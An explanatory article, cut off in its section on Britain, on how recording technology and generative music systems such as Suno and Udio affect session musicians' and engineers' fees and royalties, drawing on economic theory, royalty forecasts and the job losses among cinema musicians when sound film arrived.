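# How Music Technology, from Synthesizers to Generative AI, Affects the Work and Pay of Musicians

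## How session musicians and recording engineers are paid

A commercial recording is usually the work of many more people than the artist whose name is on it. Session musicians are players and singers whom a label, producer or composer hires, by the session or the project, to perform on someone else's recording. Recording engineers record, mix and master the music. Since the 1960s, new technologies have taken over parts of this work: synthesizers, drum machines, samplers, home computers and, in the 2020s, software that turns a typed sentence into a finished song with vocals. Musicians have feared for their jobs each time. The song-making software has also raised the worry that recordings may become so cheap to produce that few people will pay much for them.

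What a machine costs a musician depends on the task it takes over and on the kind of payment attached to that task.

### From demo to release

Paul Simon wrote "Bridge Over Troubled Water", which Simon and Garfunkel released in 1970. After writing a song, a songwriter normally makes a demo, a rough recording that lets other people hear how the song goes. Songwriters who can't sing or play well enough hire someone to perform on it. Then someone arranges the song, deciding which instruments play, in what key and in which bars, and writing out parts for players who need them.

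Art Garfunkel sang the lead. Larry Knechtel, who played the grand piano, and Hal Blaine, who played the drums, were session musicians from a loose group of Los Angeles players whom Blaine later named the Wrecking Crew. According to American Heritage's *The Wrecking Crew* (2025), a magazine history of the group, Blaine accompanied his own drumming on the song by slamming tire chains on the floor.

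Roy Halee engineered the record. A recording engineer chooses and places the microphones, sets the levels and records each performance. In mixing, an engineer balances the separate tracks, shapes their tone, adds effects such as echo and combines the tracks into a stereo recording. In mastering, the last step, an engineer adjusts the overall loudness and tone so that the song sounds good on different equipment and beside other songs, and prepares the version used to make all copies. A producer usually oversees the whole process and may do several of these jobs.

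Tasks in a recording session overlap, and pay does not always reflect who did what. Blaine told American Heritage that nine times out of ten the producer or arranger wanted the written parts used only as a guide, so the players were in effect a team of arrangers. They also often went uncredited. Jim McGuinn was the only member of the Byrds who played on "Mr. Tambourine Man", and the Monkees only sang on their first two albums, but the labels left the session players' names off the records to preserve the impression that the bands had played everything.

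### Fees, royalties and licences

A session musician's basic income is the session fee, a flat payment for a block of time, traditionally three hours. Blaine remembered working three and sometimes four such sessions a day, six days a week. The fee is the same however many copies the record sells. Engineers similarly charge by the hour, by the day or at a set price per song for a mix or a master. Some draw a studio salary, and a sought-after mixer can sometimes negotiate a small royalty as well.

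Unions negotiate minimums for some of these fees. In the United States and Canada, the minimum for players comes from the *Sound Recording Labor Agreement*, which the American Federation of Musicians negotiates with record labels including Sony, Warner and Universal. Singers have a separate union contract. Many sessions aren't covered by any such agreement, especially those for independent artists and in home studios, and the two sides agree on the fee themselves. Most engineers in popular music have no comparable minimum.

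Some session players are paid again when their recordings are put to a new use. For instance, a union contract can require a film company that licenses an old recording to pay the players again. American law also gives session players a share of the royalties that internet and satellite radio stations pay for recordings. Half goes to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artist, and 5% to session players and backing singers. This rule does not cover on-demand streaming services such as Spotify.

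The featured artist, the person or band named on the release, earns a royalty, which is a percentage of the recording's income. On a streaming service, that income depends on the recording's share of all listening. A label typically withholds the artist's royalty until it has recovered its advance, which usually includes the cost of making the record. Songwriters earn royalties from a separate copyright, in the composition. Paul Simon therefore earns money when another singer's version of "Bridge Over Troubled Water" sells or is played on the radio, but Knechtel, who played piano on the original, earns nothing from that version.

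Production music is made for licensing to film, television, advertising, games and online video. Library companies offer it to buyers, who pay to license a track or subscribe to the whole library. The composer either keeps a share of the licence money or sells the track outright for a fee, and may also collect songwriter's royalties when a programme airs. Composers often play, record and mix these tracks alone, so the income from one licence may have to cover all of this work.

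These arrangements expose people to different losses. A session player's income depends on the number of sessions they play and the average fee. An artist on a royalty earns a share of the money from streams of their recordings, once the label has recovered its costs. When producers switch to drum machines, drummers lose sessions straight away, and their old hits make up for little of the lost income, however many people still stream them. An artist can lose money without being replaced in the studio, either because other recordings draw listeners away or because each stream pays less. A lower payment per stream cuts the income from every song the artist has ever released.

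A recording artist can gain financially when a drum machine replaces a session drummer. Suppose a label spends $10,000 on a record, including $2,000 on session players, and the artist's royalty is 20%. The record must bring in $50,000 before the artist's share covers those costs and the label starts paying royalties. If the artist programs the drums and bass instead of hiring players, the threshold drops to $40,000. Recording contracts ordinarily work this way, which is one reason musicians don't all have the same interest in whether machines replace session players.

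Lost sessions are also harder to see than lost royalties. An artist can see a fall in streaming income on a royalty statement, but a session player gets fewer calls and may never learn whether the cause was a machine, a cheaper player or a change of fashion.

### The machines and the tasks they can take over

A synthesizer is an electronic instrument that generates sound from electrical signals or digital calculation. It can supply string, brass and bass parts, but somebody has to play or program it, so some of the work that other musicians lose goes to keyboard players and programmers. A drum machine plays programmed rhythms using synthesized or recorded drum sounds. It can replace the drummer, and it spares the engineer the slow job of setting up microphones around a drum kit.

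A sampler is an instrument or program that plays back recordings of real sounds at chosen pitches and times, so a keyboard player can stand in for a flautist or a choir. A sample library is a packaged set of recorded notes and phrases that lets one person imitate an ensemble. Session musicians get some work performing the notes for these libraries, but what a string section records for one library can be used in thousands of later scores without anyone hiring string players for them.

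These instruments all use MIDI, a data format from the 1980s that records which notes to play, when and with what expression, but contains no sound. *Start Songs with MIDI* (2026), a guide from the song-generation company Suno, gives the example of a MIDI part that could come out as a guitar line or a trumpet part, depending on how the user had set up the device receiving it. A single keyboard performance can therefore replace both a guitarist and a trumpeter.

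A digital audio workstation, or DAW, is software for recording, editing and mixing music on a computer. It does much of what musicians used to rent a commercial studio for, and it lets them do their own engineering, with varying results. It also reduces the number of people a recording needs at once. American Heritage notes that studios in the early and mid-1960s had four tracks at best, so producers had to bring in many players to perform together. A DAW has practically unlimited tracks, so one person can play every part in turn.

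With each of these tools, someone still has to decide on the notes and put the recording together. A generative music system produces finished audio from a text prompt or other short input. It can write the words and melody, arrange them, and generate the instruments, vocals and final mix in a single step. A fully AI-generated track is one whose audio comes entirely from such a system. Many uses of these systems do not result in a fully AI-generated track. For example, a songwriter may generate a demo and then book a band to record the final version, in which case the demo singer loses a fee but the band is still paid.

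### What Suno and Udio produce, and at what price

Suno, one of the best-known generative music systems, released its current models, v6, in September 2026. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes three versions: a flagship and a less predictable "wild" model for subscribers, and a smaller, faster model open to everyone. Shulman praises the sound quality, but he is Suno's chief executive and has an interest in selling the product. He also writes that users can start from text, audio, an image or a video, change a single word of the lyrics, isolate the guitar from a riff and build a beat around it, or ask for a gospel choir to sing the chorus of an existing song. Adding that choir in a studio would mean hiring singers and an engineer.

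Suno developed v6 with Warner Music Group, BMG and the distributor Believe. It is retiring its older models, as it agreed to when it settled with Warner in November 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*).

Several features let producers use Suno in the ordinary process of making a record. According to Suno's home page, *AI Music Generator*, users can export a song as up to 12 stems, which are separate, synchronized files for the voice and instruments. A producer can therefore keep the generated drums and discard the rest. The more expensive Premier plan includes Suno Studio, which Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026) describes as a digital audio workstation that runs in a web browser. Since November 2026, users have also been able to upload a MIDI file and have the model play the notes exactly as written. This is probably the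 Suno feature closest to a session musician's traditional job of performing a part that somebody else has composed. The company has also expanded beyond music. It launched a speech tool in October, and in November Brody's *Introducing Visuals* (2026) announced the launch of a video tool with separately sold credits.

Both companies sell monthly subscriptions that include credits for generating music. The lower price in each range below is for customers who pay by the year.

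| Plan | Price per month | Credits | Downloads | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno Free | $0 | 50 a day (10 songs) | 7 in total | No |
| Suno Pro | $8–10 | 2,500 a month (up to 500 songs) | 20 a month | Yes, for downloaded songs |
| Suno Premier | $24–30 | 10,000 a month (up to 2,000 songs) | 60 a month, unlimited from Studio | Yes, for downloaded songs |
| Udio Standard | $8–10 | 2,400 a month | None | No |
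| Udio Pro | $24–30 | 6,000 a month | None | No |

Suno's prices come from Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, and the song counts for its paid plans come from its own price page, *Spring Sale*, as of April 2026. Udio's prices come from Toolradar's price-comparison page *Udio Pricing 2026* (2026). Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026) also lists a $120 Suno plan, called Platinum, with 15,000 song credits and 120 downloads a month.

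The download limits matter more than the subscription prices. Until September 3, 2026, a Pro subscriber could download every song, so $10 bought up to 500 tracks for commercial use, or two cents each. Suno then introduced the monthly caps, which *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) presented as a way to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. At 20 downloads for $10, a track that a subscriber can release or sell now costs 50 cents, 25 times as much. A song and all its stems count as one download, and customers can buy more downloads, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Premier subscribers who work in Studio have no cap, so heavy users can continue much as before for $30 a month. These sums exclude the time people spend writing prompts and sorting through the results, but they are still far below the cost of a three-hour session.

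When Udio made its deal with Universal Music Group in October 2025, it switched off downloads of audio, video and stems and raised subscribers' monthly credits, according to its *Changes associated with the Universal Music Group ("UMG") partnership*. Each request returns two songs of up to 130 seconds, according to rgb.ir's *Udio, and the downloads that were switched off*, a third-party reading of the company's help pages from August 2026. When Udio first sold subscriptions, users could extend a track to 15 minutes, as The Decoder's *AI music app Udio rolls out new features and subscription plan* reported at the time. In July 2026 the company added copy protection to its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Since Udio's terms allow only personal, non-commercial use, a film-maker or a label cannot legitimately use its output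 in place of a session player's. Udio can still compete for the time people spend listening to music, while Suno can both compete for that time and replace session players' work.

Music technology may have reduced the amount of paid work for session musicians and recording engineers. It may also have made recorded music worth less to the people who license it and listen to it, now that a passable song costs cents to make. One could happen without the other. If cheap tools lead many more people to make records, engineers may have more mixing work even while the average recording earns less.

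## What economic theory and industry forecasts predict

Producers hire session players to make recordings, so the amount of session work depends on how many recordings people want as well as on what machines can do. Economists call this derived demand. A cheaper drum machine affects session work in two opposite ways. One is displacement, in which producers use the machine instead of drummers, who lose paid tasks they used to do. But the machine also lowers the cost of a recording, and if people respond by making and buying many more recordings, musicians get some of the extra work, which economists call the scale effect.

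### When cheaper music creates work

Alfred Marshall described derived demand in the 1890s, and John Hicks worked out much of the mathematics in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). In the textbook case producers compete with one another, players' fees stay the same, and there are constant returns to scale, so twice as many players and machines produce twice as much music. A 1% fall in the machine's price then changes the demand for labour by about

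−m(σ − η)%

Here m is the machine's share of the cost of a recording. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily producers can switch from players to machines. If σ is 2, producers use 2% more machinery per player when machines become 1% cheaper relative to players. The price elasticity of demand, η (eta), is the percentage increase in the amount of music people want when its price falls by 1%. When machines get cheaper, musicians gain work only if η is larger than σ.

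Suppose machines make up 40% of the cost of a recording, σ is 2, and the machine's price falls by 10%. Producers then want 20% more machinery per player. To make the same amount of music, they use 12% more machinery and 8% fewer players. The cost of a recording falls by 4%, and competition forces producers to cut their prices by the same percentage. How much more music people then want depends on η.

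| | Weak response (η = 0.8) | Strong response (η = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour lost to machines | −8% | −8% |
| Labour gained from extra music | +3.2% | +10% |
| Net change in labour | −4.8% | +2% |

In real markets, a label may keep the savings instead of cutting prices. Buyers then have no reason to buy more music, and players lose the full 8%. Players get fewer sessions if a union contract fixes the fee, but where fees are negotiable they can keep some sessions by accepting lower pay.

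The formula also works only for small price changes. It treats m as fixed, but when σ is above 1, producers spend a growing share of their budget on machines as machines get cheaper. If the machine's price falls by 99% in the table's weak-response case, the formula gives a 47.5% drop in labour. An exact calculation that keeps σ at 2 gives 98.8%, because m rises from 40% to over 98%. Generative systems are a more extreme case because nobody could buy one ten years ago, so the price was in effect infinite.

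With the strong response, the same exact calculation implies that a 99% price fall gives players more than six times as much work, but also that people consume about 10,500 times as much music. Someone who listens for three hours a day can listen at most eight times as long, which would fill all 24 hours. Once people have no more hours for listening, the scale effect stops, but producers can keep replacing players.

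Neither extreme is a forecast, because σ is unlikely to stay at 2. If no machine can replace the lead singer at any price, σ falls towards zero once machines do everything else, and the singer keeps working.

For streaming listeners, η is probably close to zero. A subscriber pays nothing extra for another hour of music, so making recordings cheaper to produce gives them no reason to listen longer. People who pay for recordings to be made might respond strongly, such as amateur songwriters who could never afford a demo or video-makers who used to do without a soundtrack. Their new recordings help musicians and engineers only if they still hire some. They might hire someone to mix a home recording, but they wouldn't need to hire anyone for a fully AI-generated track.

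### The cost disease

Derived demand explains what happens when machines get cheaper. Even if machines don't change, musicians can become too expensive to hire, because rising wages in the rest of the economy push up their pay.

In *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), the American economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why orchestras and theatres are always short of money. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players about as long to perform now as it did in the 1800s. A car factory needs fewer hours of work per car every year, so it can raise wages without raising prices. Orchestras have to raise wages too, or musicians will eventually leave for better-paid jobs, but they have no such savings to pay for it, a problem that became known as the cost disease. If wages rise 2% a year faster than prices and a concert still takes the same hours of work, concerts double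 in price relative to other goods in 35 years.

Recording lets a label sell a million copies of one performance, but making the recording still takes hours of work. In a 1985 paper with Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff, Baumol studied industries that combine an input that keeps getting cheaper with one that doesn't. Suppose a session costs $500 for equipment and $500 for players, and the price of equipment halves every five years while players' pay stays the same. After 20 years, the equipment costs $31 and the players account for 94% of the bill. As the players' share grows, producers have more reason to look for ways to do without them.

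Generative systems make that possible for recordings but don't change the cost disease in live music, so concerts should keep getting more expensive relative to recordings. The theory doesn't predict how many concerts people will pay for at those prices.

### Superstars

Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why a few performers earn vastly more than others who are nearly as good. Listeners don't accept several mediocre singers as a substitute for one great singer, and recording and broadcasting let a singer reach a million people with hardly any more effort than a thousand. Together, these facts turn small differences in talent into enormous differences in income. Rosen credited part of the idea to Marshall, who had written about the opera singer Elizabeth Billington and argued that the number of people who could hear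 a human voice limited a singer's earnings.

In a simple example, 100 towns each pay a local singer $50,000 a year. Recording then lets the best of the 100 singers serve every town for $5,000 a year per town. That singer's income rises tenfold to $500,000, the other 99 lose their jobs, and total spending on singers falls by 90%. Economists later tested this prediction on the spread of American television.

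Session musicians can't become superstars in Rosen's sense, because they earn a flat fee. But they can lose work in a superstar market if the artists who used to hire them no longer find an audience.

It's less clear that generative systems will make stars richer. Recording and streaming had already made it almost free to deliver a song to one more listener, whereas generation lowers the cost of making the song. If listeners care a lot about the difference between a great singer and a passable one, a flood of passable tracks shouldn't reduce the great singer's income much. It is a bigger threat to artists whose listeners would be about equally happy with something else.

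The cost of session players also doesn't matter much to a hit. *Playing to the Algorithm*, which uses an economic model of how listeners, labels and Spotify respond to one another, puts the fixed cost of a song that enters Spotify's Top 200 at $170,000. If $2,000 of that goes to session players, replacing them saves just over 1%, far too little to lead to many more such songs. In production music, where one person may do everything and promotion costs little, the same $2,000 could be most of the budget.

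How much a few artists dominate also depends on how listeners find songs. In one simulation in *Playing to the Algorithm*, Spotify recommends whatever is popular and ignores individual taste. This creates a superstar effect, in which profit margins on the songs that enter the market rise to 40% and listeners' welfare falls by 13%. Random recommendations also leave listeners 4% worse off than the actual system does, because fewer songs come out. A platform's recommendations could therefore affect which artists can afford a band as much as production costs do.

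### Do listeners gain from more releases?

A more optimistic argument about cheap music is that it helps to try more songs because nobody knows in advance which ones people will love. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2016) applied this argument to the period from 2000 to 2008, when digital technology made recordings cheaper to produce and sell and the number of new releases tripled.

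Suppose songwriters offer 3,000 songs and labels can afford to release 1,000. If labels could pick perfectly, the 2,000 rejected songs would all be worse than the released ones, and listeners would gain little from hearing them. If labels could only guess, the rejected songs would be just as good on average, and would include about 20 of the 30 best. Real labels are somewhere in between. Using several plausible models of how well labels can predict a song's appeal, Aguiar and Waldfogel found that tripling the number of releases benefited consumers substantially more, perhaps over ten times more, than it would have if everyone had known the hits in advance.

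Listeners gain from this, but musicians may not, because someone who finds a new favourite song among the extra releases still pays the same for their subscription.

Generative systems can supply the extra songs. According to PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024), a consultants' report, Suno's users were generating about 860,000 tracks a day in July 2024, or six million a week. Streaming services were receiving about one million new songs a week from all sources. Almost 40% of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI in some way, according to Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026). That figure includes songs people made with some AI help, and it is a share of releases, not of listening.

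But Aguiar and Waldfogel's argument holds only if the extra songs are nearly as good as the existing ones, or at least vary a lot in quality. Generated songs may not meet that condition, because someone can pay 50 cents for a track without believing in it, while the songs rejected in 2000 came from people who had cared enough to write them and often to record them.

A small difference in average appeal matters most among the best songs. Suppose there are 100,000 human-made songs whose appeal follows a bell curve, and 200,000 generated tracks whose appeal varies as much but is one standard deviation lower on average. About 15,900 of the human songs and 4,600 of the generated tracks are at least one standard deviation above the human average, so listeners get considerably more decent music. At least three standard deviations above that average, where the hits would be, there are about 135 human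 songs and 6 generated tracks.

Books have followed this pattern fairly closely. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel studied ebooks on Amazon, where the number of new titles rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They sampled over 330,000 titles at random, used the number of customer ratings to measure each book's readership, and ran an AI detector on the opening text of about 48,000. The share of new books with detected AI text rose from almost none in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than others from the same category and month.

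Reimers and Waldfogel compared book categories where releases grew quickly with those where they grew more slowly. They found no improvement in the 200 most popular new books of each category and month, but lower-ranked books did get better. They estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value of books to readers beyond what they pay, by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, when releases had tripled. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers substitute one book for another. A later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), replaced the 7% in the abstract with "only modestly".

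The weaker appeal of AI books was due more to their authors than to the software. New and less successful authors were more likely to use AI, and when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap in appeal between AI books and others shrank by well over half. The remaining gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025 as the technology improved. Established authors also released more books than before.

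More releases don't necessarily bring more income, however. Krass, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, summarizes another study of AI-written books, which found that the books were "displacing revenue and top ranks through sheer volume". Reimers and Waldfogel did not find AI crowding out human work in their own data, but they note that earlier research on stock images and anime-style art did.

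Listeners might fare better with music than readers have with books, because trying a song takes much less time than trying a novel and recommendation systems can test a track on a few people before offering it to more. But the evidence from books suggests that Aguiar and Waldfogel's result applies much more weakly to generated tracks, which would add plenty of music that some people enjoy but few if any hits.

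### How CISAC arrived at 24%

PMP Strategy's report is better known for its forecast that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. The forecast loss is €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years. CISAC, the international umbrella organization for collecting societies, announced the forecast on December 4, 2024, in the press release *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024). Collecting societies collect royalties for songwriters, composers and their publishers when broadcasters, streaming services, shops and others use their compositions.

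The music forecast doesn't include session musicians or recording engineers among "creators". It covers only royalties that pass through collecting societies, so it excludes session fees, mixing fees and artist royalties. PMP Strategy left out voice cloning on the grounds that it mostly concerns performers' rights. Its estimate of losses counts only income that fully AI-generated music would replace, and excludes the effects of AI mastering and editing tools.

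To get its result, PMP Strategy divided the societies' income by source and projected each part to 2028 as if generative AI didn't exist. It then deducted a percentage from each part for music that AI would replace:

| Source of royalties | Share replaced by 2028 | Main reason PMP Strategy gives |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 30% | Generated music in mood playlists, social media, games and video soundtracks |
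| TV and radio | 22% | Generated background music, mainly in cheaper productions |
| Live and background | 22% | Generated music in shops and restaurants |
| CD and video | 21% | Generated music in video games |

The forecast depends almost entirely on these percentages. Digital royalties make up about 45% of the total, so if AI replaced 15% of them instead of 30%, the headline figure would drop from 24% to about 17%. PMP Strategy estimated the percentages from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts, not from data on what buyers or listeners had done. The interviews took place between July and September 2024 with more than 50 people, and covered film and television as well as music. The collecting societies and CISAC's staff also helped to build and validate the assumptions.

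In PMP Strategy's forecast for streaming, the scale effect is very small. The firm expected the streaming market to grow from €36 billion in 2023 to €57 billion in 2028, when generated music would bring in €1.4 billion of new spending and take about €10 billion from music made by people. Because listening time is limited, generated music probably would take most of its revenue from existing music. But a €10 billion loss would require generated tracks to earn about 18% of all streaming revenue, and nothing in the theory makes that share likely. PMP Strategy did expect composers with famous names to be relatively safe, as Rosen's model also suggests, because the makers of expensive films and games would still want them.

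The 24% is a share of what creators would earn in 2028 without AI, not a cut from their current pay. If €4 billion is 24% of that income, the total would have been roughly €16 billion, and €12 billion would remain. The societies collected €12.59 billion for music in 2024, up 7.2%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. So the forecast is closer to four years without growth than to the loss of a quarter of today's royalties, though four years without growth would still leave songwriters poorer after inflation.

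CISAC paid for the study and says it did so "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies". It uses the results to ask governments for stricter transparency rules and payment for creators. PMP Strategy calls its work independent and doesn't guarantee its conclusions. The people who supplied the crucial percentages had a reason to prefer high ones, though that doesn't make the 24% wrong. The calculation also leaves out licence fees that AI companies might pay to creators. Since then, Suno and Udio have signed licensing deals with major music companies.

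### The studies for GEMA, SACEM and APRA AMCOS

Before CISAC's forecast came out, the consultancy Goldmedia wrote two similar ones, both titled *AI and Music*. The report for the German society GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM estimated that 27% of creators' income would be at risk by 2028. In the 2024 report for APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties in Australia and New Zealand, the figure was 23%.

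| | PMP Strategy for CISAC | Goldmedia for GEMA and SACEM | Goldmedia for APRA AMCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Worldwide | Germany and France | Australia and New Zealand |
| Completed | November 2024 | January 2024 | August 2024 |
| Income at risk in 2028 | 24% | 27% | 23% |
| Cumulative loss to 2028 | €10 billion | €2.7 billion | A$519 million |
| Members surveyed | None | 15,073 | 4,274 |

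The Australian loss figure comes from *AI and Music*, APRA AMCOS's page about the report. The size of the report's survey comes from Limelight's *AI and our music industry brace for impact*.

Goldmedia cites the societies' internal data and its 16 expert interviews as the basis for its European forecast of a 27% loss. The forecast doesn't come from its large surveys, which asked members how they used AI and what they thought of it. Goldmedia expected the loss to reach €950 million in 2028, which implies that GEMA's and SACEM's members would otherwise have earned about €3.5 billion.

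The agreement among all three studies on about a quarter offers limited reassurance because the studies are closely connected. One firm produced two of them, collecting societies paid for all three, and GEMA, SACEM and APRA AMCOS are members of CISAC. If experts in this small circle shared a mistaken view of how quickly buyers would switch to generated music, the error would affect all three forecasts.

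### Royalties since the forecasts

Royalties have kept growing so far. Schlinger (2026) reports in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* that CISAC's societies collected a record €15.5 billion in 2025 for all kinds of creative work, 11.3% more than in 2024. Music accounted for about €14 billion of that. However, about 52% of the growth came from the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which collects royalties from streaming services in the United States and was included in the figures for the first time. Without it, music royalties grew by about 5%, to around €13.2 billion.

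That is already more than the €12 billion PMP Strategy forecasts creators will receive in 2028. Royalties would have to start falling for that euro figure to be correct.

Digital royalties allow a closer comparison because PMP Strategy published yearly figures for streaming. It expected creators to receive 8.2% of streaming revenue without generative AI, but 7.5% in 2025, 7.2% in 2026 and 6.4% in 2028 with it. Given its forecast for the size of the market, creators' streaming income should have grown by about 9% between 2023 and 2025 with generative AI, or 19% without it.

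Digital royalties actually grew by 11.2% in 2024, according to GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025), and by 27.9% in 2025. Without the MLC's contribution, the 2025 figure is about 12%, for total growth of roughly 25% over the two years. Creators' digital income therefore exceeded even the growth PMP Strategy had forecast for a world without generative AI. The comparison is rough because CISAC's digital category also includes royalties from video services and social media.

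Among the other sources of royalties, live and background music brought in 7.7% more in 2025, although PMP Strategy had expected shops and restaurants to switch to generated music. TV and radio royalties fell by about 3%. Broadcasters may have begun using generated music, but they have also been losing viewers to streaming for years, and the totals don't show how much of the fall, if any, is due to generated music.

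Other parts of the industry also grew. Worldwide recorded music revenue rose 6.4% to $31.7 billion in 2025, its eleventh consecutive year of growth, according to the record companies' trade body IFPI (Beach, 2026, *Music Industry Hits Record $31.7B as Artists Go Direct-to-Fan*). The research firm Midia estimates that music publishers' revenue recently grew almost 10% to $12.2 billion (Schlinger, 2026, *Midia sieht starkes Wachstum im Music Publishing*). APRA AMCOS (2026) describes its results for the year to mid-2026 as record-breaking.

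These figures make a large early loss unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one, because royalties might have grown faster without AI. The forecasts put most of the damage in 2027 and 2028, and the latest complete royalty figures end in 2025, before Suno released its current models.

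## Sound film, recording and television: counts and natural experiments

Musicians have already been through a change comparable to the one forecast for generative AI through 2028. In the mid-1920s, cinemas across the United States hired musicians to accompany silent films. By the early 1930s, most cinemas played recorded sound and thousands of the musicians had lost their jobs. The musicians' union and the government counted them at the time, so the size of the loss is fairly well known.

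### Cinema musicians before and after sound

Film had created most of these jobs. Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, wrote in *President Weber's Annual Report* (1931) that about 60,000 of the union's members made their living from music alone. Until early 1928 about a third of them worked in theatres, up from barely a tenth before the film industry grew. An ordinary cinema had one to seven musicians, while the grandest had orchestras of 50 to 75.

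In August 1927, a year after the first sound picture, *Don Juan*, the United States had 140 sound projectors, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931). By January 1931, 13,128 of its 21,993 cinemas had sound.

The Bureau used a union tax to count the musicians who lost work. Every employed member had to pay 2% of their income into the union's defence fund, so the number of theatre musicians who paid is a good guide to how many had jobs.

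| Union's financial year | Theatre musicians who paid | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–29 | 19,780 | |
| 1929–30 | 13,860 | −5,920 (−30%) |
| 1930–31 | 9,795 | −4,065 (−29%) |

The two-year loss was 9,985, or half of the union's theatre musicians. The Bureau printed 9,885, a subtraction error repeated in *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film. The union's New York branch counted a similar fall, from 3,200 theatre musicians in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

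The true loss was probably larger. Some cinemas had installed sound before the first of these years, and the tax records leave out non-union players, including most small-town musicians, according to *Labor Troubles*, a history of the film industry's unions. The decline also continued after 1931. Chicago once had about 2,000 cinema accompanists, but by the mid-1930s only 125 cinema jobs remained, according to 99% Invisible's *One Year*, a podcast episode about the union.

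### Sound or the Depression?

The stock market crashed in October 1929, in the middle of these layoffs, so some of the musicians might have lost their jobs anyway.

At first, though, weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Local 802 AFM, the union's New York branch, which takes the figures from the historian Robin D. G. Kelley. In August 1931, the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote that the slump had only recently begun to affect the film business seriously. The first year's 5,920 lost jobs, about 60% of the total, therefore came mostly while the business was still growing.

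In the second year, the Depression did more than sound film to put cinema musicians out of work. Many cinemas combined films with vaudeville, a live variety show, and their orchestras had survived the arrival of sound because the acts still needed accompaniment. When attendance fell, owners cut the vaudeville to save money and dismissed the musicians.

Washington, D.C. allows a closer comparison. In November 1931 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) published a study of the city's cinemas, which it chose because it believed the slump had hurt Washington less than any other city of its size. Every cinema there already had sound. The city's cinemas were segregated, and the Bureau counted permanent musicians in each kind:

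| Cinemas | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White audiences, films and live shows (3) | 78 | 61 | 22% |
| White audiences, films only (33) | 92 | 9 | 90% |
| Black audiences (12) | 23 | 2 | 91% |

Eight relief players in the white cinemas lost their work too. Some of these cinemas had installed sound as early as December 1927, but the layoffs all came in October 1930, when the owners signed a new agreement with the union. Collective bargaining may have delayed the layoffs for years.

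The three big cinemas with live shows dealt with the same union in the same slump, yet they lost only 22% of their musicians. If the film-only cinemas would have cut 22% without sound, then sound accounts for the other 68 percentage points of their loss. This is a crude version of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a group thought to be unaffected. But the three big cinemas also showed sound films, which may have caused some of their 17 job losses. If so, 68 points is too low.

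Musicians gained almost nothing from the record attendance, because one recorded score could serve every screen in the country. *Labor Troubles* reports Weber's estimate that about 250 players in Hollywood studios made up the entire film music industry in 1930. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a union estimate that another 500 to 600 musicians earned a living from radio. Even if all of these jobs had been new, they would have replaced fewer than one in ten of the lost cinema jobs.

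Projectionists did much better. Their union's membership, which also included stagehands and studio mechanics, grew from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the whole increase to projectionists. Neither this growth of about 7,700 nor the Washington figures support the big cinema chains' claim that sound had created more jobs for projectionists than it had destroyed for musicians. Washington's white cinemas went from 69 licensed projectionists and 34 assistants to 107 licensed projectionists, a gain of only four jobs. But the assistants' pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40.

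### What happened to Washington's musicians

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also followed up on 101 musicians who had lost jobs in Washington's white cinemas. A year later, 11 had full-time work in music, mostly in hotels and restaurants, and 19 had part-time work, such as teaching or playing on the radio. Another 21 had gone into other occupations, 20 had left the city, and 22 had found no job. The Bureau couldn't find out what had happened to the remaining eight.

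Its investigator visited about 50 of them at home. An organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher in the same cinema for $10, plus $15 for handling its advertising. Another organist, a widow with two children, went from $42.50 a week to $16 in a department store. A few were happier, including a man who had been studying law while he played and started work as a lawyer within a week of losing his job. But most of those the investigator met were dissatisfied and hoped to return to music.

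Radio was the obvious place to look for work, and it was growing quickly. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. The 1931 sum would have covered the wages of only about 13 full-time cinema musicians in Washington. In four weeks of April 1931, 81 musicians shared $5,086, or about $63 each. Cinemas had paid most of their musicians more than that in a single week.

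### Britain

British cinemas installed sound slightly later. In September 1928 *Talking Films*, an Australian and N.Z. Press Association cable from London, forecast that two-thirds of British musicians would lose their jobs within two years. It added that cinemas had created more than 3,000 orchestras, and that the Musicians' Union wanted a guarantee that owners would keep at least a third of the players.

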